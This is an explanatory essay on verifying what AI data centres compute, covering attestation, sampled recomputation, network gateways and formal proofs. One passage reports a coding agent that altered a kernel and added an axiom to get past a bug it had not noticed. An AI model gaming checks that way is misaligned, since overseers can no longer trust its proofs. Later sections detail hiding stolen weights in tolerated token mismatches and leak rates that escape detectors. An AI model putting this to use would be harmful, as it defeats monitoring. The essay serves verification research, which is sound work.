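# Where to place verifiable guarantees in AI computing: minimal mechanisms, chips, cloud or deployment

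## What a guarantee rests on, and the layers that can carry it

AI companies run their models in data centres that outsiders cannot see into. Regulators, customers and rival governments may want to know what happens there. People in the young field of AI verification study how outsiders could find out without relying on the operator's word, but they disagree about which part of the computing infrastructure should provide the proof. Some want small devices that check from outside, some want rules and signatures built into the chip itself, and others would put the duty on the firms that rent out computing power or deploy models.

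A company might claim that one of its data centres serves only a model that a regulator has approved, and an outsider would need a way to check this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists very similar claims as targets for current engineering work: that the model running on certain machines is a specific one that passed certain tests, and that the machines are only answering queries and not training models. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds such checks.

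### What the outsider has to believe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes the terms Prover and Verifier from computer security. The company is the Prover, the party that runs the computation and makes a claim about it, and the outsider is the Verifier.

The company could publish a hash of the approved model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file. Its servers could then report the hash of whatever they have loaded. But the company controls the servers and could program them to report the right hash while running something else, so the Verifier needs a report that the company cannot forge.

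The usual answer is attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines three roles. An Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises it, and a Relying Party uses that appraisal to decide whether to trust the Attester. In the data-centre case, one outsider may well play both of the last two roles. In a typical scheme, the manufacturer places a secret signing key in the chip. As the machine starts, each stage of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip stores the hashes. The Verifier sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes, so the company cannot replay an old answer. The Verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's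 certificate and the hashes against a list of expected values.

A valid signature still leaves much to take on trust, because the company's claim can be false even when the signature checks out. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor, the supply chain and the handling of keys. Attestation also covers a particular model version only if the system is built to measure the model file along with the start-up software, and not all deployments do this today. The claim follows from the signature only if the key has not leaked, the manufacturer has certified only genuine chips, the approved software has no hole that would let the company swap the model after the measurement, and the machines that attest are the ones that answer customers.

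A guarantee is a claim about a computation that someone other than its operator can check, together with the assumptions under which the check is sound. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term a little more narrowly in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, as the protection mechanisms, from hardware to software, that together enforce a security policy. In the example, the base includes the chip, its firmware, the drivers and the program that loads the model. It probably also includes the server's operating system, which alone can have millions of lines of code.

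Nothing described so far would stop the company from serving an unapproved model. Verification means finding out whether someone kept a rule; enforcement means preventing, halting or punishing a breach. Baker and colleagues distinguish the two, citing nuclear arms control, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. They also note that some hardware would do both, because a chip that blocks a forbidden computation makes a separate penalty unnecessary.

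### What the machines compute, from chip to application

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on large amounts of data and adjusts the weights. During inference, the model answers requests while its weights stay fixed. Serving a model means running inference for users. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs and TPUs.

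This work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. By a common rule of thumb, a standard language model needs about two FLOP per weight to process one token (a word or a piece of one) in inference, and about six in training. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The finished model could produce about 30 trillion tokens of answers with the same number of operations. So the Verifier could not determine from an accurate count of operations alone whether the data centre had been serving customers or training a new model.

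Existing rules mostly count training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that this threshold places no obligation on inference. Developers can shift work between training and inference. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer.

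Between the arithmetic and the user lie several layers, and a check could sit at any of them.

| Layer | What it handles | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | The arithmetic, the accelerator's memory, and the built-in code that starts the chip and guards its keys | The chip designer writes the firmware; the owner holds the chip |
| Server and network | The host processor, operating system and drivers, and the traffic between accelerators | The data-centre operator |
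| Data centre | Power, cooling, physical access and the cables to the outside world | The data-centre operator |
| Cloud provider | Customer accounts, the allocation of machines, metering and billing | The provider, sometimes the AI company itself |
| Model serving | Loading the weights, queueing requests and generating answers | The deployer, the firm that puts the model into use |
| Application | The product around the model: instructions, filters, tools and user accounts | The firm that sells the product |

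The right-hand column matters because the parties in it may or may not belong to the same firm. If a company rents its machines, the cloud provider can observe their use and keeps its own records. If it owns the data center, the operator, the provider and the deployer may all be the Prover.

### Reliability, integrity and compliance

People often say that a system is "verified" without saying what anyone verified, and at least three different claims hide behind the word.

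Reliability means that the machine computed correctly. Chips occasionally return a wrong number without raising an error, and engineers can check for this by running the same job twice and comparing the results. In the example, a reliability guarantee would mean that the servers carried out the model's arithmetic as written, but it would not establish which model they ran.

An integrity claim is a claim that the approved model ran unaltered. The company might substitute a compressed version to save money, or retrain the model slightly and lose a safeguard in the process. The integrity claim would then be false even if every multiplication were correct. Attestation that covers the weights addresses this, as does recomputation, which means running part of the declared work again elsewhere and comparing the results.

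Compliance is the claim that nothing forbidden ran, and the word "only" makes the company's statement a compliance claim. This is much harder to establish, because even perfect evidence about every answer customers received doesn't show what a rack in the next room was running. Baker and colleagues break the task into parts. The Verifier has to confirm that the declared uses are accurate and follow the rules (a company might honestly declare an unapproved model), that the known machines did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden machines. For a claim about a single site, the Verifier still has to check for hidden machines, but only in that building. A Prover intent on cheating would choose the part where it was least likely to be caught, so the whole check is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

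Judging compliance also requires a rule, which the hardware does not supply. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the replay of recorded inputs and outputs in one stage of its scheme and the legal assessment of those computations in a later one. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, makes a similar distinction. Attestation returns facts such as the model's identity and the amount of computation it used, while people contest claims of harm away from the device. A signature also cannot establish whether the regulator was right to approve the model.

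### Three positions

Cankaya and colleagues argue for keeping the trusted part as small as possible and checking from outside. They would build on minimal mechanisms, which are small, simple components that each do one checkable thing. Their main example is a passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre so that a second party can observe the same signal. A gateway at the edge of the data centre would hash all traffic in and out, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash for checking in a separate facility. Splitters would let the Prover see everything that reaches the Verifier, so the two sides would not have to trust the same processor. They write that this "places the root of trust in physics". The design assumes that someone physically monitors the site to ensure that no cable bypasses the gateway. Amodo is building a similar pilot, with network taps and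 recomputation on a rack of Nvidia accelerators. The view is related to the end-to-end argument, an older case from network engineering for keeping the lower layers simple.

Others would put the guarantee into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that has access to all the information and instructions passing in and out. The processor could sign a statement that a model's training took less than some number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. Its firmware could also enforce rules, which the chip's owner or a group of states might set. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the signing keys. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator,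 already provide some of the groundwork. The Chip Security Act, American legislation on locating exported chips, covers one narrow use of the idea.

The remaining position relies on organisations to provide the guarantee. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Providers already hold billing and usage data that could probably show whether a large job is training or inference and how much computation it used. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have pressed for know-your-customer rules like those banks follow, and Ansari considers how such duties might extend to inference and to the firms that deploy models. China already regulates largely at this level. In a September 2026 interview with The Indian Express, the China technology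 analyst Poe Zhao said the country's binding rules depend mainly on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public, though regulators may then also examine the training data and algorithms.

One can hold more than one of these views. Baker and colleagues want several largely independent layers of checking, including whistleblowers and intelligence services, so that one can catch what another misses. The disagreement is over which layer to rely on most. The answer depends on whether hardware can stay secure when its owner attacks it, or when rival states distrust each other's suppliers; what can be observed from each layer; and whether evidence of a violation is enough if the infrastructure can't prevent one.

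### The setting in late 2026

Few people paid attention to these questions until AI companies began to talk about slowing down. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. The head of Anthropic has since outlined legislation that would include speed limits and outside evaluators working inside the companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.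 In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

Officials have moved partly in the same direction. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies that signed an accord with the White House agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors for model safety by the end of the month.

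For now, outsiders see what the company chooses to show them. METR, an independent evaluation group, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run from November to January, the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asked how outsiders could know, since they had not seen the original date and would not see the new one. The newsletter still believed that something had moved, because Anthropic's share prospectus also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work for audit. They judge the basic version of their proposal too weak to verify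 a slowdown under adversarial pressure, but estimate that additional measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

Talks between the United States and China are at an earlier stage. The two governments agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI, but in mid-November VOA (2026) reported that a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also spoke against global AI rules there (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), so official support for talks falls short of support for inspections. Researchers from both countries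 have gone further than their governments. Five days after the meeting, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) set out how the two states might turn shared safety commitments into claims that each could check, using mechanisms it describes as varying in maturity.

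## Why engineers keep the lower layers simple

The end-to-end argument dates from 1984, when Saltzer, Reed and Clark published *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. The paper is about which layer of a system should perform a function such as error checking. Its answer is usually the application at the ends, because doing the same work lower down is often redundant or adds too little to justify the effort.

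### A file that every hop delivers correctly

Suppose a program copies a file from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and B reassembles the file and writes it to its own disk. A lot can go wrong. The disk may return bad data. A bug in the file system or network software may corrupt a block during copying. The processor or memory may have a transient error, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either machine may crash halfway.

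The designers could strengthen each step separately, with duplicate copies, timeouts and retries. But guarding against bugs this way requires every program that handles the file to be correct, and whoever wrote the copying program did not write them all. Saltzer and colleagues prefer a single check at the end. A stores the file with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. After B writes the file, it reads the copy back from its disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers differ, A sends the file again.

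Even if the network were perfectly reliable, the copying program would still need its checksum, because the disks, memory and software can still fail. The checksum also catches network errors, so a better network reduces retries but doesn't affect whether the file finally arrives intact. The general claim is that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the endpoints, because only the application has the criteria for success.

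One network at MIT computed a checksum on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined its local networks. Programmers assumed that this made the whole route reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. The data still passed the check on every hop, and over time the fault corrupted source files of an operating system. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

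Saltzer and colleagues make a similar point about delivery receipts. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, sent the sender a receipt whenever it delivered a message to the target machine. These receipts were of little use to applications, because a machine can receive a message and still fail to act on it.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" concedes that lower layers can improve performance. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred, and a program checks only the finished file. A file of 100 packets arrives whole with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the program needs about three attempts on average. For 1,000 packets, the probability falls to about 0.004%, and the average rises to about 23,000 attempts. If the network resends each lost packet itself, the longer file takes only about 1,010 transmissions. Some reliability in the lower layers is therefore well worth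 having, though it needn't be perfect.

Putting a function in a lower layer also has drawbacks. It adds overhead for every application, including those that don't need it, and the lower layer may lack the information to do the job well. In a live phone call, for example, holding back sound until the network has resent a damaged packet is worse than playing the damaged sound, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. For a recorded message, the delay does little harm and accuracy matters more. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" therefore calls its argument a guideline and warns that designers must identify the ends carefully.

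### Small enough to prove

Security engineers have a separate reason to keep the base small. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called this principle "economy of mechanism" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Ordinary use exposes many bugs but rarely a hole in a protection mechanism, because ordinary users don't try forbidden ways of gaining access. Finding such a hole takes line-by-line inspection, which is practical only if the design is small and simple.

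When the base is very small, engineers can prove properties of its code as well as inspect it. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, or an operating-system kernel cut down to the few functions that need unrestricted access to the hardware. Device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They specified what the kernel should do in every situation and proved that the C code never does anything the specification does not allow. The program Isabelle checked every step of the proof.

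The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods that others could reuse. It ran to 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of C. Student projects and a port to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed 144 more. Changes to the code also required new proof work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. With this much work involved, it was practical to prove only components that were small and seldom changed.

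The seL4 proof still depends on some assumptions. In 2009 the team had to assume that the compiler was correct, but an automatic tool now checks the compiled code on supported processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the handling of the processor's caches are correct. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing channels, in which a program reveals information by how long it takes. Finally, devices that can read and write memory directly are assumed to be either absent or well behaved. This assumption would matter a lot in an AI data centre, because accelerators normally exchange data with the host in this way.

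DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, took up the approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One HACMS project built on seL4 to demonstrate a complete system, ultimately for an unmanned military aircraft. A verified kernel is attractive in such a design because it can keep programs apart, so engineers can protect the flight controls without first proving all the software on board correct.

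### Whether AI-written proofs allow a larger base

A small base matters less if proofs become easy to produce. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) identifies the effort of writing proofs by hand as the main obstacle to verified software. Its method gives a general coding agent a whole lemma and lets it choose how to write the proof. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. However, the benchmark supplies the theorems, and deciding what to prove is a large part of the work on a new system.

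The best evidence on a whole system comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines that was not designed to be verified. The work took 102 days, including building the framework. The proof covers the start-up code, the assembly, a disk controller with direct memory access and the compiled binary, including several things that seL4's proof assumes. It doesn't show that programs can't leak data to each other, or that the system will keep making progress. The two projects proved different things, so the comparison is loose, but that difference alone can't explain the fall from person-years to months.

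A proof checker checks the development, which is about 1.6 million lines long, so people only have to read the definitions that give the final theorem its meaning. For the theorem about what appears on the console, these come to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 lines of a standard formal model of the RISC-V processor, which together are nearly four times the length of the kernel. Other people also use and maintain the processor model, which helps, but the project found a bug in it.

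The researchers also had plenty to do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents poor at choosing abstractions, and more than once threw away days of work and started again with a more precise goal. One agent altered the kernel and added a new axiom to get past a bug it had not noticed. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving power failures was vacuous, because it assumed that the machine restarted after each failure with a fresh disk instead of the disk as the failure had left it. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that they had not read in full.

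A larger collection of code has the same weak point. In Philipp (2026), *The Prover Is the Judge*, coding agents wrote and verified nearly all of 77,700 lines of security software. In one illustrative comparison, human effort fell by a factor of 20 to 40. But for most modules, the proofs establish only that the program won't fail while running, for instance by reading outside its memory. In a module for SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the recipe for session keys. The proofs still passed because nobody had specified the recipe as a property to prove. The mistake surfaced in an end-to-end check, when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

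AI can also help make the base smaller. Many verification tools rely on solvers, large programs that search for a counterexample and report when none exists. Nobody can check such a report just by reading it. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had solvers attach a certificate to each answer, and had AI agents write small certificate checkers and prove the checkers correct. The work exposed soundness defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. With the certificates, users no longer have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust, among other things, the proof assistant, some file-reading code and the people who reviewed the specifications.

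The size of a base that engineers can practically prove correct is growing quickly. The operating system on a typical AI server is still thousands of times longer than xv6, but length may not remain the main obstacle to proving it correct.

Engineers can specify exactly what it means for the weights in memory to match a given hash, but it is far from clear how anyone would specify as exactly what it means for a model to be harmless.

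### A model swapped between the checks

The MIT gateway has a counterpart in AI. A hospital might test an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and pay a hosting company to serve it. The company's storage system confirms that the downloaded file's hash matches the published one. The accelerators correct flipped bits in their memory and do the arithmetic correctly. An encrypted connection ensures that nobody alters the answers on their way to the hospital.

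An engineer adds spare machines for busy hours. To save memory, these machines round the weights more coarsely after loading them, when the hash check has already passed. At peak times the router sends 5% of requests to the spare machines, which accept the same requests and reply under the same model name. Every layer still passes its own check, but some of the answers the hospital receives now come from a model it never tested.

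The hospital can find this out without examining any of those layers. It runs 200 test questions through its own copy of the model, with randomness switched off, and records the answers. It then mixes the same questions in with its ordinary requests at busy times and compares the replies. If the compressed model gives a recognisably different answer to half of the questions, each question has a 2.5% chance of exposing the swap, and the chance that at least one of the 200 does is 1 − 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The hospital would have to allow for small differences between machines, which can change an answer even when the right model is running.

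The end-to-end argument applies well here because the hospital knows which model it wants, and its check would work just as well if the fault lay in the storage system or in a layer nobody had thought about. A signed report that the company loaded the approved weights would be more like the ARPANET's receipt, because it would not establish that those weights produced the answer.

But the example assumes an honest mistake. A company that wanted to cheat could try to recognise the test questions and send only those to the full model. A cryptographic proof of which model replied would prevent this, but it would require considerable computation. The original file transfer example has the same weakness. Clark and Blumenthal point out in *The end-to-end argument and application design* that a dishonest computer could corrupt the file and still return the checksum of the correct version.

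### When the operator is the one to constrain

By 2001 Clark, who co-wrote the original argument, was reconsidering it. In *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, he and Blumenthal observe that the 1984 examples assume ends "in willing cooperation", such as A and B both wanting the file to arrive. Many ends on the public internet don't cooperate willingly, as spam shows, and making the network trustworthy when its users are not seems to require more machinery in the middle.

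Blumenthal and Clark sort the cases by how much cheating a government can tolerate. To collect tax on online sales, a government might require browser makers to build in a function that tracks taxable purchases. Some people would get altered browsers, but the law could discourage that, and the government might accept the remaining loss. It can tolerate less cheating with wiretapping, because nobody can compel terrorism suspects to use only law-abiding software, and the one conversation they encrypt may be the one that matters. Blumenthal and Clark conclude that the end-to-end argument was never appropriate for a requirement that only the network can meet.

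The 1984 paper already contains a small exception of this kind. It recommends that applications do their own encryption, but allows that the network might also encrypt everything, to guard against a user or program at the endpoint that deliberately sends out data it should not.

AI companies can be in the same position as that user. Suppose a company secretly trains a model above an agreed limit. The training data leave its storage, pass through its accelerators and come back as finished weights. The company is at both ends of this process, and from its point of view everything has gone well. Checksums confirm that the weights are intact. A verified kernel would protect the forbidden job from interference just as it would any other job. Klein and colleagues explicitly separate mechanism from policy in managing memory. seL4 leaves allocation decisions to programs outside the kernel, so the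 proof has to show that the mechanism works, not that the policy makes sense.

The test for any proposal to keep the base minimal is whether the party at the end wants the property in question. A minimal base makes the property robust if that party wants it, but otherwise leaves it unenforced. A company training a model wants its arithmetic to be right, because errors spoil its training runs, so it will check for them unprompted. A hospital wants to use the same model it tested. Nobody at either end of a secret training run wants a limit on training. A user who asks a model for help with a crime would rather have no safety filter, so a check on the user's side doesn't help.

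A company may dislike a limit but still want to prove that it has kept to it, because a contract or treaty depends on the proof. It then has reason to cooperate in verifying the work it declares, and a small, open mechanism suits this purpose because both sides can inspect the device. It has no such reason to reveal work it would rather hide. As with the tax on online sales, a regulator would have to judge how much could go undeclared before the rule no longer served its purpose.

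Clark and Blumenthal later proposed replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", which means putting a function wherever someone can be trusted to perform it. They add that this raises the question "trusted by whom?" Copyright holders, for example, wanted manufacturers to build "trusted systems" that would stop people from copying music, but the people who owned these machines had less reason to trust them than the copyright holders did.

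For AI, this means that a component's size doesn't determine whom it serves. A chip with a thousand lines of verified firmware is easy to inspect, but a Verifier gains little from it if the operator can decide what the firmware reports. Supporters of minimal mechanisms can reasonably reply that the Verifier should be an endpoint too. A passive splitter achieves this while staying simple, but it can't halt a computation, and the recorded traffic helps only if the Verifier can work out from it what the machines were doing.

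## Checking by re-running work and recording network traffic

The practical case for minimal mechanisms starts with recomputation, which doesn't require the Verifier to trust the company's chips, firmware or operating system. A false record of a job won't match a correct re-run, whatever those components did. The company also doesn't have to replace its accelerators. Baker and colleagues count this among the main advantages of checks outside the chip, since engineers could add some versions of these checks to insecure accelerators that are already installed.

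### Commit first, sample afterwards

Recomputation works in four steps:

1. The Prover logs each piece of work: the input, the output, the version of the model and anything else that someone would need to repeat it.
2. It hashes the records and gives the Verifier the hashes, which commit it to the records but reveal almost nothing about their contents.
3. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the Prover has to produce the records behind them.
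4. A facility that both sides accept confirms that the records match their hashes, runs the work again and compares the results.

The Prover must commit to its records before it learns which ones the Verifier will pick. Otherwise it could make those accurate and invent the rest.

If a fraction p of the records is false, a record picked at random is true with probability 1 − p. If the Verifier picks k records independently, all of them are true with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With one record in a thousand false and 3,200 challenges, this is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 3,200 challenges work as well for a billion records as for a million.

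The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record. If it did so only half the time, the effective value of p would halve and the chance of detection would fall to about 80%. The Verifier could make up for this by doubling the number of challenges.

Sampling is weaker against rare violations. If one record in a billion is false, 3,200 challenges have about a 1 in 300,000 chance of finding it. The method therefore suits an adversary that must cheat on a large scale to gain anything and is also "covert", the cryptographers' term for one that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. Sampling can put an upper bound on how much of a data centre's work was misdeclared, but it can't rule out a single short forbidden job.

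The checking itself takes little computation. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) considers a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and handles about 6,000 tokens per request. Re-running 3,200 requests would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

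That estimate covers 50 batches of 64 requests each, where a batch is a group of requests that a server processes together. If a cheating company falsified whole batches, the Verifier would have only 50 independent samples, and the chance of detection would drop to about 5%. The Verifier would do better to sample one request from each of 3,200 batches.

### Why honest runs disagree

Repeating a job often gives a different result, which complicates the comparison. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

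An accelerator splits each long sum into pieces and adds them in parallel. How its software splits the sum depends partly on the batch size, which rises and falls with demand. The arithmetic for the same question can therefore differ slightly at different times of day.

These differences are usually tiny, but they can change a model's output because it writes one token at a time. When two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then continues from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times with randomness switched off and produced 80 different outputs.

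Their solution is to have the Verifier feed the recorded answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, instead of writing the answer again. At each position, the Verifier works out which token the model would have chosen after the recorded text so far, so one disagreement doesn't affect the rest. The single pass is also several times faster than writing the answer, because the accelerator can handle all the positions at once.

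Most services also choose tokens partly at random, so the two sides have to share the random seed. In one common method, the software adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the candidate with the highest total. Anyone with the seed can recreate those numbers. For a reported token t, the DiFR score is

δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T·gₜ),

where ℓ is the model's score for a candidate, g is the random number from the seed, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness matters. The result is zero if the Verifier would have picked the same token. It is small if the two tokens were nearly tied, and large if the reported token should have lost clearly.

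Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. They could detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, when the weights had been compressed from 16 bits to 4, much as the hospital's hosting company did on its spare machines. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. In these detection tests, the altered setup produced every token, so it would be much harder to detect if a company used it for only one answer in twenty.

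Mixed hardware also made the test less sensitive. When the honest runs came from two types of Nvidia accelerator, the standard score could not reliably detect a small rise in temperature on the largest model. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps made the rise reliably detectable again.

In another version, the Prover also sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values, and two tokens are then enough to reveal the use of 4-bit weights. But the fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, so a company could make up an answer, run it through the right model and submit a valid fingerprint.

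### Room for hidden messages

An operator can misuse the mismatches that a check tolerates. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an intruder who controls a server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights inside ordinary-looking answers. Their limit holds for any method the intruder uses. If the check would accept any of n tokens at a position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ n bits.

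For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, this was less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. The body of the paper gives a false-positive rate below 0.01%, but the abstract gives 1%.

Later tests showed that such a check is hard to turn into a usable alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that 0.4% to 1.75% of the tokens in honest answers did not match the re-run, depending on the model, and that between 41% and 87% of the answers contained at least one mismatch. An alarm set to go off at the first token classed as dangerous under Rinberg and colleagues' rule went off in almost every honest run of 250 answers.

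The paper's own method combines weak evidence from many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each answer. Mismatches that are unusual in honest traffic raise the score, and answers without them can lower it. The method raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If the honest traffic used for calibration is like the traffic under test, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

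In the tests, this method raised no false alarms and caught intruders who did not know the random seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed could leak about 0.03 bits per token from one of the models without setting off the alarm within 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that stealing a whole model this slowly may be impractical, but that small secrets could still get out.

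### Getting exactly the same result

If re-runs matched exactly, there would be no benign mismatches and far less room for hidden messages. One way to get exact matches is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out an accelerator's arithmetic. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab built kernels that give the same result at any batch size but reduce throughput by about 20%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since described similar kernels for its V4 models and reports minimal overhead.

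Cankaya's own approach leaves the software unchanged and records the conditions of each run. The Verifier needs to know the type of accelerator, the exact weights, how the model was divided among the chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the service runs, and logging it takes one whole number per step.

With these conditions fixed, two widely used inference programs gave identical results down to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type in different data centres. The exceptions came from kernels in which several parts of the chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish. In Cankaya's tests, the exceptions appeared only in some kernels for models with compressed weights.

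The Verifier may not need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia accelerator. In the most complicated part of a small Qwen model, its results matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared. The program is slow, but Cankaya estimates that a few dozen server processors could re-run the 3,200 requests in a day.

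Exact re-runs can also reveal whether a company secretly added requests to a batch, because the extra requests would usually change the rounding errors in the last digits of the declared results. This doesn't always work, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, as did all batch sizes when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Kernels like DeepSeek's would remove this evidence completely, so a regulator worried about hidden requests might prefer a company not to use them.

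Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services use a mix of accelerators and software. Which checks are possible also depends on who is checking. A customer comparing hosting companies can't make them run particular kernels or hand over their batch logs, but a regulator or treaty could.

Training is harder to check than inference because the calculations that adjust a model's weights are more likely to use additions whose order varies. According to Cankaya, whose experiments covered only inference, developers of leading models already prefer deterministic alternatives because they make training more stable. A Verifier could start from a saved copy of the weights and repeat a short stretch of training, but Baker and colleagues list the detection of code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem.

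The imitation program also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Cankaya's inspection of one such model suggests that extending the program would not require new kinds of arithmetic.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Re-running a sample tests the records a company hands over, but the company could leave some work out of its log. The Secure Gateway Device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would address this by recording all traffic between the accelerators and the outside world. It would sit on every data link between them, typically just inside the point where the data centre removes internet encryption. If re-runs of declared work can account for everything that leaves, the company can't send out the results of undeclared work over those links.

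The device has to satisfy both the Verifier, who worries that the Prover will hide messages in the traffic, and the Prover, who worries that the Verifier will learn its trade secrets or read its customers' data.

Each packet of data has a header with addresses and bookkeeping numbers, some of which the sender can choose freely. A component called an active warden overwrites the freely chosen values and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right connection. Some of the new numbers have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection. But if either side chose these numbers alone, it could use them to send hidden messages.

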